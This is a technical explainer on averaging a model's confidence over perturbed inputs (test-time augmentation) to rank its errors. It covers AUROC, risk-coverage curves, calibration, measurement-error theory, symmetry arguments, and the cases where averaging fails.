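# Averaging a model's confidence over perturbed inputs to rank its errors

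## Ranking errors by confidence, and what is averaged

Models that label images or answer multiple-choice questions usually attach a probability to each answer, and people use that probability to guess which answers are wrong. If they sort the answers from most to least probable, the mistakes should collect near the bottom, where someone can check them. Averaging over perturbed inputs can improve this ranking without retraining the model. One makes several altered copies of an input, such as a photograph shifted by a few pixels or a reworded question, runs the model on each copy, and averages the probabilities it gives to the answer it gave for the unaltered input.

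Averaging might improve three things. Wrong answers might rank further below right ones in confidence. The answers might be right more often, if the average is used to choose them. And the probabilities might better match how often the model is right. Each needs a separate measurement, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

### Raw confidence

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A neural-network classifier typically computes one number per class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

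$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class $c$ with the highest probability. The raw confidence is the probability of that class on the unaltered input, $p(c \mid x)$, which most papers call the maximum softmax probability.

Training doesn't guarantee that this number is the real chance of being right. If softmax outputs equaled the true probability of every class given the input, raw confidence would be the best possible score for deciding which answers to reject. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, credit that result to work going back to Chow in 1970. Real networks don't meet this condition, so other scores may do better.

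### Measuring a ranking

Suppose a model gives five answers, three right and two wrong. Sorted by raw confidence, they look like this:

| Raw confidence | Outcome | Share accepted so far | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The usual summary of such a list is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It has a simple meaning that doesn't require drawing the curve: it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The answer at 0.99 beats both wrong ones, and so does the answer at 0.90. The answer at 0.70 beats the one at 0.60 but loses to the one at 0.85. That is five wins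 out of six, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. (Some papers, *ShiftGuard* (2026) among them, count errors as the positive class. With a score that rises with doubt instead of confidence, the number comes out the same.)

The last two columns of the table give the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of answers accepted after rejecting the least confident ones, and risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. Rejecting more answers does not always lower the risk. In the table, risk rises from 1/4 at 80% coverage to 1/3 at 60%, because the further cut rejects a correct answer and keeps a wrong one that has higher confidence.

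*ShiftGuard* averages the error rate over all the steps to get a single number, about 0.197 for this list. Lower is better, and the best possible order of these five answers would give 0.13.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, plot a small network's error rate against the share of its most confident predictions that are kept. The network classifies images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and is wrong on about 5% of them. If a user keeps only the 80% of predictions with the highest confidence, the error rate drops to about 0.5%.

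An accurate classifier can still rank its errors poorly. Cattelan and Silva discuss EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate classifier for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. With raw confidence as the score, its error rate never gets below 5%, however many answers one rejects. They then tuned the confidence score without changing the network or its answers, and reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage (the share of answers kept). So the network's outputs contained information about which answers were wrong that raw confidence captured poorly.

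### Why calibration is a separate matter

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. About 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The five answers above have an average confidence of 0.81, but only 60% of them are right, so the model is overconfident.

Now square every confidence. The five become 0.98, 0.81, 0.72, 0.49 and 0.36, and their average drops to 0.67, a good deal closer to 0.60. The order hasn't changed, so the same five pairs out of six come out right, and the AUROC is still 0.83. The same goes for any strictly increasing function applied to every score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the point for calibration methods in general: a map that preserves order accepts exactly the same answers at each coverage. (A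 map with flat stretches is another matter. Rounding confidences into a few bins creates ties, and the ranking inside each bin is lost.)

This is also why the risk-coverage curve counts answers instead of using a fixed confidence cut-off. A cut-off of 0.8 accepts three of the five answers before the squaring and two after it, though the ranking is identical. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) recommends thresholding by the number of rejected answers for this reason.

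Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict stock movements. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its predictions tie. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives 0.6 to each correct prediction and 0.4 to each incorrect one. Its calibration is bad, since predictions at 0.6 are always right and those at 0.4 are always wrong. But its AUROC is 1, and an investor could avoid losses by acting only on the predictions at 0.6.

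Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, divides every logit by one number, the temperature $t$, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Scaling preserves the order of the classes within each input, so the model's answers don't change, but it may change how inputs rank by confidence.

As *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) works out, the new confidence is

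$$p_c^{(t)} = \frac{p_c^{1/t}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/t}}$$

and the sum in the denominator involves every class's probability. Two answers with the same raw confidence can therefore end up with different scaled ones.

Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which one input has logits (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). At $t = 1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at $t = 3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Raising $t$ flattens the probabilities. For the first input, this raises the probabilities of both lower classes. For the second, the only close competitor was already almost level with the top class, so the top probability falls less. This reversal can't happen with two classes, because the other class's probability is one minus the top one and the scaled confidence always rises with the raw one.

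Temperature scaling can change the ranking by raw confidence, although Kalita and Singh (2026) write in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that it does not. The change was very small in their own measurements on four image datasets, where the AUROC moved from 0.950 to 0.951 on one and stayed the same to three decimals on the rest. The effect can be larger. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the AUROC for most of 523 ImageNet classifiers and lowered it for some, mainly those with a fitted temperature above 1.

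Temperature scaling only adjusts the outputs the model gave on the original input, while averaging over altered copies of that input adds outputs from new runs of the model.

### The averaged score

Averaging a model's outputs over perturbed inputs began as a way to improve accuracy. For AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut five patches out of each test image, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the softmax outputs over the ten. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) traces how this became routine under the name test-time augmentation, which means running a trained model on several versions of an input and combining the outputs. Researchers later used it to estimate how far to trust an answer.

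Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, derive the averaged score by asking how accurate a classifier is on one particular scene. If one had many photographs of the same dog, taken from different angles and in different light, one could count how often the classifier got them right. In practice there is only one photograph, and its correct label is unknown. They therefore use altered copies of that photograph, which are mirrored, shifted, zoomed, or changed in brightness. Instead of counting correct answers, they average the probability that the classifier gives to the answer it has already chosen.

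Each copy that goes through the model is a view, and the unaltered input counts as one of the views. With $m$ views, and $T_i$ standing for the alteration that produces view $i$ (so that $T_1$ does nothing), the averaged confidence is

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(c \mid T_i x)$$

The class $c$ is the model's prediction on the original input, and it stays the same in every term. If the model classifies the original as a cat, $r(x)$ is the average probability of "cat", including on views where the model predicts "dog".

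The calculation takes $m$ runs of the model instead of one, but it needs no training and uses only the output probabilities. The alterations must be label-preserving, meaning that they leave the correct answer unchanged. Mirroring a picture of a dog meets this requirement, but a mirrored house number often isn't a number, so Bahat and Shakhnarovich left mirroring out for digits. They report better rankings than raw confidence gives on every image dataset they tried.

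### A worked example, and some scores that look similar

In this example, answers A, B and C each have four views, the first of which is the original input. Only A is right.

A's class gets 0.95, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.94 on the four views, an average of 0.945. B's class gets 0.97, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.60, an average of 0.605. Another class gets 0.68 on B's third view, so the model would have answered differently there. C's class gets 0.98 on all four views.

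| Score | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Averaged confidence | 0.945 | 0.605 | 0.98 |
| Mean of each view's highest probability | 0.945 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Vote share | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Standard deviation across views | 0.011 | 0.239 | 0 |

Raw confidence ranks B above A, and averaging reverses them. A's confidence barely changes, while B's falls because its 0.97 depended on the particular framing of the original input. There are two pairs of a right and a wrong answer (A with B, A with C). Raw confidence orders neither pair correctly and averaged confidence orders one correctly, so the AUROC rises from 0 to 0.5.

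No score built from these views can tell C apart from an equally steady right answer, because the model makes the same mistake on every view. Vote share ties A and C, which earns half a point of AUROC but doesn't flag C as an error. Averaging would also lower the score of a right answer that varies across views, the reverse of B, and that would hurt the ranking. The method improves the ranking only if wrong answers lose more probability across views than right ones do.

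The other rows of the table are easy to confuse with averaged confidence, and papers sometimes use similar names for them.

The mean of each view's highest probability uses whichever class ranks first in each view. For B, that includes the 0.68 for a different answer, so the mean is 0.70 instead of 0.605. This score is never lower than averaged confidence, and the two are equal when the original answer ranks first in every view. The gap can be wide when the views disagree. If one view gives "cat" 0.9 and the other gives "dog" 0.9, the mean of the highest probabilities is 0.9, but the averaged confidence in "cat" is at most 0.5.

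Vote share is the fraction of views on which the model gives the same answer as on the original input. It ignores the probabilities, so an answer with probability 0.55 counts as much as one with probability 0.97. It is also coarse, because with four views, including the original, it can only be 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 or 1. On an easy dataset, most answers will tie at 1.

Ties on that scale also cause problems for risk-coverage curves. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes earlier software that treated each tied answer as its own step on the curve, which in effect orders tied answers at random and adds noise. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the expected error rate over all orderings of the tied group.

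A disagreement score measures how much the outputs differ between views. The standard deviation in the table is one example. Kalita and Singh use the average absolute change in the top probability between the original and each altered view. They note that this score records no change when an answer flips to another class at the same confidence. Disagreement scores also ignore the level of confidence. An answer with a confidence of 0.40 on every view has no spread, so it ranks as safer than A by that measure, even though its averaged confidence is low.

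The measured results also depend on what is averaged. On fourteen networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found an AUROC of 0.939 for mean confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted views, against 0.920 for raw confidence. On a different set of thirteen models, mean confidence only tied with raw confidence, at 0.865, and label agreement between views scored 0.742. Averaging confidence over altered views did not worsen the ranking of errors on those thirteen models, but someone who tested only label agreement might well have concluded that the views were useless for this purpose.

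The remaining variant averages each class's probability over the views and picks the class with the highest average. The answer for B would not change, since the rival class could average at most 0.39. But suppose there are two views, with "cat" ahead by 0.55 to 0.45 on the original and "dog" ahead by 0.80 to 0.20 on the altered copy. "Dog" then has the higher average, 0.625, so the model's answer changes from "cat" to "dog".

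This is the original use of test-time augmentation. Shanmugam and colleagues found that it nearly always raised overall accuracy, but a little over a third of the labels it changed for one ImageNet network were wrong after the change. Bahat and Shakhnarovich note that anyone who adopts the new answers has to score those instead of the original ones, which means replacing $c$ in the formula with the newly chosen class.

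### Why a fair comparison keeps the predictions fixed

Once the answers change, the AUROC no longer measures ranking alone. In the earlier example, five answers had confidences of 0.99, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, and the ones at 0.85 and 0.60 were wrong. If an improved predictor corrects the mistake at 0.60 and leaves every confidence unchanged, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Pairing each of the four right answers with the one wrong answer now gives four pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in only two of them, so the AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.50.

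The new predictor is no worse for having fixed the error that was easiest to spot and kept one that is hard to spot. Ashukha and colleagues point out that each model makes its own mistakes, so telling right answers from wrong is a different problem for each model, and their AUROCs aren't comparable. A model can also raise its AUROC by making additional mistakes that it is unsure about. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns of this incentive and recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve for comparing different models.

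That measure has the opposite weakness. In the same example it improves from 0.197 to 0.157 only because there are fewer errors to accept. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) raises this problem with ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are averaged. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single model, so its curve can be lower even if it is no better at identifying its own errors. The paper uses AUROC instead. Galil and colleagues also defend AUROC for comparing models of different accuracy, arguing that it discounts the accuracy differences that distort other measures, and they used it to compare their 523 classifiers.

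A survey of hundreds of unrelated models probably can't avoid some compromise of that kind, but a test of averaged confidence can, because it compares two scores for one model. One can run the model on the original inputs, mark each answer right or wrong, and then compute both raw and averaged confidence for those same answers. AUROC is then calculated over the same pairs of right and wrong answers for both scores, and both risk-coverage curves end at the same error rate at full coverage. Any difference in AUROC must come from how the scores order the answers. If a study instead compares raw confidence in the original answers with averaged confidence in answers selected by averaging, the difference in AUROC mixes a change in ranking with a change in errors, and the two AUROC figures alone aren't enough to separate them.

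## Statistical theory: when an average ranks better than a single score

Averaging could improve the ranking of a fixed set of answers in two ways. First, the score from a single view contains noise that depends on the view and not on whether the answer is right, and averaging cancels part of it. Second, altered views might lower the model's confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones.

Most of the theory about noise comes from medical statistics, where researchers study how much harder it is to tell sick people from healthy people when a blood test is unreliable or a radiologist reads the same X-ray differently on two days.

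### How noise weakens a ranking

A biomarker is a quantity, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that doctors measure to tell whether someone has a disease. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, treat each laboratory reading as a true value plus a random error. They judge a biomarker by its AUROC, computed over sick and healthy people instead of right and wrong answers.

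The same model works for confidence scores. Write the score that an answer gets on view $i$ as

$$s_i = t + e_i$$

Here $t$ is the stable part, the answer's average score over all the ways someone might photograph the same scene or word the same question. The noise $e_i$ depends on the view and averages to zero.

Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with variance $v_1$, and those of wrong answers another with variance $v_0$. Call the difference between the two means the gap. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random and subtract their scores, the result is also normal, with the gap as its mean and $v_1 + v_0$ as its variance. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

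$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_0}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Each variance is the sum of a stable part and a noise part. Noise leaves the gap alone but makes the denominator bigger, so the fraction shrinks towards zero and the AUROC moves towards $\Phi(0)$, which is 0.5.

*A Flexible Method for Diagnostic Accuracy with Biomarker Measurement Error* (Wang and Feng, 2023) gives an example in which noise with the same variance as the true values lowers a biomarker's apparent AUROC from 0.83 to 0.75.

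Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, added artificial noise to real results from a blood test for brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in 126 infected and 656 uninfected cattle and water buffalo. The original AUROC was 0.973. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 in the underlying optical readings lowered it to 0.959, and doubling the standard deviation lowered it to 0.933. Noise that was 0.1 too high or too low on average still gave an AUROC of 0.959, because shifting every score about equally barely changes their order.

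### What remains after averaging

Now average the scores from $m$ views. Let the noise on each view have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the noise on any two views of the same input. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, and averaging divides the total by $m^2$:

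$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

The second term in the bracket vanishes as the number of views grows. The first doesn't, so the noise variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the gap is 1, and right and wrong answers each have a stable variance of 0.36 and a noise variance of 0.64. With one view, the total variance in each group is 1, and the AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.760. With ten views and a correlation of 0.5, the noise variance falls to $0.64 \times 0.55 = 0.352$, the total variance in each group is 0.712, and the AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{1.424})$, or 0.799.

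| Views | Correlation of noise | Noise variance left | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.640 | 0.760 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.582 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.780 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.799 |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.804 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.861 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.881 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second view helps about as much as adding the next eight, and all views after the tenth add only 0.005 in total. The correlation between views matters far more than their number, since ten independent views do better than any number of views correlated at 0.5.

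Real views are probably closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, expects very high correlations because every view goes through the same model. The views also come from the same input. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels doesn't change the light, the dog's pose or the camera angle, so these will mostly affect the score as they did on the original.

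(One could also count everything that the views share as part of $t$. The remaining noise would then be uncorrelated if someone drew the alterations independently at random, and the stable variance in the example would be 0.68 instead of 0.36. The limit is 0.804 either way. Someone who only has the views can't tell shared noise from a stable property of the input.)

In a similar experiment by Swensson, Gur and colleagues (1999), *Gains in accuracy from averaging ratings of abnormality*, six radiologists each rated 529 chest films six times for five kinds of abnormality. Averaging one reader's six ratings of a film improved accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, by a relative 30%. Averaging one rating from each of the six readers improved it by 39%, and averaging all 36 ratings improved it by 58%.

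Swensson and colleagues estimated that about 51% of the variance in a reader's ratings was random error that changed from one reading to the next. Another 14% came from that reader's consistent reactions to particular films, and 35% came from differences among the films that all readers saw. Averaging six readings by one person can remove five-sixths of the random error variance, or about 43% of the total variance, but none of the 14%. Running one network on several views is like having one radiologist read the same film several times, so any bias that the network shows on every view of a particular photograph will remain in the average.

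The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but probabilities between 0 and 1 can't be exactly normal. Metz and Shen (1992), in *Gains in Accuracy from Replicated Readings of Diagnostic Images*, built a similar model for repeated readings. Its predictions are exact only for averages of normally distributed scores from equivalent readers. But in simulations, and in mammogram readings by five radiologists, they found gains similar to the predicted ones when they averaged confidence ratings on a scale with a few steps. So the formula is likely to give a decent, though not exact, estimate of the size of a gain.

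The AUROC gained from a given cut in noise depends on the starting AUROC. In the example, averaging ten views with a correlation of 0.5 multiplies the fraction inside $\Phi$ by 1.185, which would raise an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.974 but one of 0.55 to only 0.559. Rosner and colleagues also found a small gain for a score that barely separated the groups. They used a urine marker of recent painkiller use to identify women with poor kidney function among 1,209 women in a Swiss study. The measured AUROC was 0.589, and correcting for noise, which they estimated from repeated samples, raised it to only 0.611 or 0.618, depending on the method. If a score ranks errors worse than chance, the gap is negative and reducing noise lowers the AUROC further.

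### The break-even point

So far the gap has stayed at 1. But an alteration can also make inputs harder to read, and then right answers may lose confidence while wrong ones, which had less to lose, stay about where they were. Averaging improves the AUROC only if

$$\frac{\text{new gap}}{\text{old gap}} > \sqrt{\frac{\text{new } (v_1 + v_0)}{\text{old } (v_1 + v_0)}}$$

With ten views and a correlation of 0.5, the right side is $\sqrt{1.424/2}$, or about 0.84. If the alterations shrink the mean gap across the ten views from 1 to less than 0.84, the average ranks errors worse than the original score does. The original is one of the ten views and keeps its gap of 1, so the two methods rank errors equally well when the other nine views have a mean gap of about 0.83.

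How far the gap can shrink before averaging does harm also depends on the correlation. With independent noise, it could shrink to 0.65 of its original size. At a correlation of 0.9 the break-even is 0.97, so a 3% loss cancels the whole benefit. Averaging very similar views therefore helps only if the gap barely shrinks, and even then only a little. Very mild alterations shouldn't shrink it much, though. Strong alterations may lower the correlation, but they are also the most likely to shrink the gap, and theory alone doesn't determine the best compromise.

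Altered views may also be noisier than the original. If two views have independent noise, the variance of their plain average is a quarter of the sum of their noise variances, so the average is noisier than the original alone when the altered view has more than three times the original's noise variance. Wang and Feng show that the best weights for combining two such measurements of one quantity are inversely proportional to their noise variances. An altered view with three times the original's variance would get a weight of 0.25 and the original 0.75, and the combination would have three-quarters of the original's variance. Averaged confidence uses the plain mean, which ignores differences in noise but doesn't require estimating the noise first.

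### Why wrong answers may lose more

Altering the input can also widen the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. The model picks the answer that scores highest on the original view. If that answer is wrong, there is a fair chance it won by luck, because a shadow or an awkward crop raised the wrong class's score above its usual level. On a new view the luck is gone and the score drops, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Right answers also benefit from luck, but they depend on it less, so their scores tend to drop less.

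In a two-class problem, for example, let the margin be the right class's score minus the wrong class's. Suppose the stable part of the margin is 0.5 for every image, and each view adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model errs when the noise on the original image is below −0.5, which happens for 31% of images.

On the original view, the chosen class leads by an average of 1.01 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, a gap of 0.37. On a fresh view of the same images, that class leads by an average of 0.5 when it is right and trails by 0.5 when it is wrong. The lead therefore drops by 0.51 for right answers and 1.14 for wrong ones, which widens the gap to 1. If the noise on the two views had a correlation of 0.5, some of the noise that favored the chosen class would also be present in the new view, and the gap there would be 0.68.

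This example favors averaging because every error in it is due to chance. Averaging has the opposite effect on an image whose stable part favors the wrong class. The model usually gets such an image wrong, and when it gets it right by chance, its confidence fades on other views. Averaging therefore widens the confidence gap only if chance answers are more common among wrong answers than among right ones. This seems likely for a reasonably accurate model, but it needs to be measured on real models.

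Widening the gap can improve the ranking as much as averaging many views. In the earlier example, raising the gap from 1 to 1.2 without reducing the noise would lift the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.802, almost the limit for unlimited views with a gap of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Averaging ten views at that correlation with a gap of 1.2 would give 0.843.

### The argument from symmetry

A more general argument for averaging starts from symmetry. A group is a set of alterations in which each can be undone by a member of the set, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single member. Mirroring an image and leaving it unchanged form a group of two, and rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. An image's orbit is the set of all versions of it that a group can produce.

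Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, assume that applying any alteration in the group to all the data would leave their distribution unchanged. For example, mirrored photographs of cats would have to be as common as unmirrored ones. They prove that when any number computed from a photograph, such as the probability a model gives to "cat", is replaced by its average over the orbit, its mean over the data stays the same and its variance falls by exactly the average variance within an orbit. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) also separates the variance within orbits from the variance across them. It explains that adding altered copies to the training data makes estimates of a model's error less variable because averaging removes the variance within orbits, though not the variance across them.

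If the data don't share the symmetry, averaging still lowers the variance but can shift the mean. Chen and colleagues show that the outcome then depends on how much the score varies within an orbit and how far the altered data are from the originals.

Even when the symmetry is exact, the theorem doesn't guarantee that averaging confidence will preserve the gap between the mean scores of right and wrong answers. Suppose the model classifies a photograph correctly and its mirror image wrongly. If predictions are made on the original input, the photograph belongs to the right answers and its mirror image to the wrong ones, so neither group has to be symmetric even if the data as a whole are. This is why the gap could widen in the example with the margins.

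Exact symmetries are easy to find in questions about graphs (sets of numbered points, or nodes, joined by links), because renumbering the nodes or reordering the list of links doesn't change the answer. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) rewrites such questions in both ways and gives them to language models. A graph of 20 nodes has about $2 \times 10^{18}$ renumberings, but a few random ones are enough to approximate the average over all of them. In the paper's measurements, the approximation error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rewritings, as it would for independent noise.

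They also compared a majority vote over 16 rewritings of the question with one over 16 sampled answers to the original question. On counting the links in 24-node graphs, Qwen2.5-7B was right 92% of the time with rewritings and 81% with repeated samples. This is evidence that averaging over views can improve answers, but not that it makes confidence better at ranking a fixed set of answers.

### When averaging fails

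Averaging can do harm if the alterations don't preserve the label. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) illustrates three cases by turning handwritten digits upside down. This symmetry is correct for a 0, which is still a 0, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, which becomes a shape that isn't a digit and is unlike anything in the data.

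Suppose a model correctly labels a 6 with a probability of 1, but gives "6" a probability of 0 when the image is upside down, so its average confidence is 0.5. A badly written 8 that the model mistakes for a 0 might get a probability of 0.7 for "0" both ways up, which ranks this error above the correct 6 in confidence. Averaging also raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer when it misreads a 9 as a 6, because the 9 looks like a 6 upside down.

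The same paper proves a lower bound on the errors of any classifier that must give one answer to a whole orbit. At best, the classifier chooses the most common label in the orbit and gets the rest wrong. If 6s and 9s were equally common, it would get half of them wrong. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends this to calibration. It proves bounds on calibration error for models with a built-in symmetry, and finds in experiments that a mismatch between the model's symmetry and that of the data can make calibration worse. The bound on errors applies to answers chosen by averaging over the whole group. It doesn't apply to a fixed prediction, because averaging can't change that prediction's error rate, but the digit example shows that averaging can still make the ranking worse.

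It is hard to be sure that altering a text input preserves the answer. Tahmasebi and Weber asked another language model to paraphrase their graph questions. The graph stayed intact in 88% of the paraphrases for 12-node graphs, but in only 67% for 24-node graphs.

Averaging can also help less if the alterations push the model's outputs towards one class. Such a push changes some scores differently from others, whereas adding the same amount to every score is harmless, as Fosgate's simulations showed. Suppose blurring makes every image look a bit more like a cat. Confidence then rises for "cat" answers and falls for the others, right or wrong. In the running example with ten views at a correlation of 0.5, suppose half the answers in each group are "cat", and the blur adds 0.5 to their averaged scores and subtracts 0.5 from the rest. The AUROC drops from 0.799 to 0.763, barely above the 0.760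 of the original view. More views won't fix this, because the push is the same every time.

Averaging also can't expose an error that the model repeats on every view, like answer C in the earlier table. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* (Vach and Gerke, 2021) describes a medical case. Doctors use a scanner to measure the active part of a tumor, but inflamed tissue around the tumor looks just like it. Every measurement is therefore too large, and so is the average, even if a different person marks the region each time. The average of repeated measurements approaches the true value only if their errors are uncorrelated given that value. If the errors are correlated, close agreement between the measurements makes the procedure look more accurate than it is.

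Tahmasebi and Weber found a case of this in language models. They asked four models whether a small graph contains a cycle (a path that leads back to its start), and all four leaned towards "yes" on graphs without one, however the graph was written. A single answer to the original question was "yes" for 48% of these graphs, compared with 62% for the rewritings taken together. Voting makes such a bias worse, because any wrong answer with a probability above one half becomes nearly certain to win as the number of votes grows. Averaging confidence doesn't amplify the bias, but the average still converges to the biased value.

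Finally, the views may be so alike that averaging them adds nothing. At a correlation of 1, the noise formula gives $\sigma^2$ for any number of views. Tahmasebi and Weber had one model paraphrase the questions it was going to answer. The rewordings were near duplicates, and accuracy didn't improve. In a test of judging whether film reviews are positive, reordering the worked examples in the prompt changed only 6–8% of the answers and moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Averaging such views doesn't make the ranking worse, but it takes $m$ runs of the model to get about the same result as one.

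### Kimura's theorems, and what error bounds leave open

Kimura proves several results about test-time augmentation for a model that outputs a single number, where the error is the squared difference from the correct value.

The main theorem is that the squared error of the averaged output is at most the average of the squared errors on the separate views. This holds because squaring is a convex function, so the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. But the theorem compares the averaged output with the average view, and most users would care about the original one. Suppose the correct value is 1 and the model outputs 0.9 on the original and 0.5 on each of two altered copies. The average output is 0.63, and its squared error of 0.134 is lower than the three views' average of 0.17 but higher than the original's 0.01.

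Kimura shows that if the errors on different views also average zero and are uncorrelated, averaging over $m$ views reduces the squared error to $1/m$ of the average for single views. This is the noise formula with $\rho = 0$ and no stable error, so ten views would remove 90% of the squared error. Kimura doesn't claim that real views meet these conditions.

The error of the averaged output equals the average error of the views minus the average squared distance of the views from their mean. This second term, called the ambiguity, explains why diverse views help, as long as they are also accurate. The formula for the best weights requires inverting the matrix of correlations between the errors on different views. Kimura points out that this matrix is generally singular or close to it when the correlations are very high, so the weights will be unstable. It may be better to leave some views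 out. In a simulation with random numbers, dropping a view left the average no worse in about 38% of cases when the correlation was 0.33, and in about 49% when it was 0.99.

None of this proves that averaging improves the ranking of errors. Suppose the output is the confidence, and the target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer has a confidence of 0.95 on the original input and 0.15 on an altered copy, which average to 0.55. A wrong answer has 0.90 and 0.30, which average to 0.60. Averaging lowers the mean squared error over the two answers from 0.41 on the original inputs to 0.28, because it greatly reduces the confidence in the wrong answer. But the original confidences ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the averages reverse that order, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

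The error bounds depend on the loss being convex. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove that averaging over more predictions is guaranteed to keep lowering the expected loss if the loss is convex, but not otherwise. For classification error, which isn't convex, they find that under some further conditions the average keeps improving on inputs where it converges to the right answer and keeps getting worse where it converges to a wrong one. They show both effects with a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless skin growths. As they averaged over more randomly thinned copies of the network, accuracy on the whole test set followed no clear trend, while cross-entropy, a convex loss, kept falling.

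Averaging has a similar effect on the pairs of right and wrong answers that make up the AUROC. With normal, independent noise, each additional view makes a pair more likely to be in the order it would have after averaging over unlimited views. This improves the ranking if that order puts the right answer higher, and worsens it if the wrong answer is higher. Averaging raises the AUROC when the gains from the first kind of pair outweigh the losses from the second. In the model with normal scores, this happens whenever the gap is positive and averaging doesn't shrink it, but no bound on squared error can establish that it happens for a real network.

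### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

One could average the logits over the views and then apply softmax, instead of averaging probabilities. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of each class's probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. For two classes, it amounts to averaging the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

The model with additive noise arguably suits log-odds better, since a probability of 0.99 has little room to rise. (Work on rephrased questions for language models uses a related model with logistic noise.) With two classes, the choice of scale can change the ranking only when there are several views to average. Here are four answers to two-class questions, with four views each:

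| Probabilities on the four views | Mean probability | After averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The mean probability ranks the second answer above the first and the third above the fourth. Averaging log-odds reverses both pairs. The first answer's three views at 0.99 have large log-odds, which outweigh its one view at 0.10. The third answer falls below the fourth because a single view at 0.001 has very negative log-odds.

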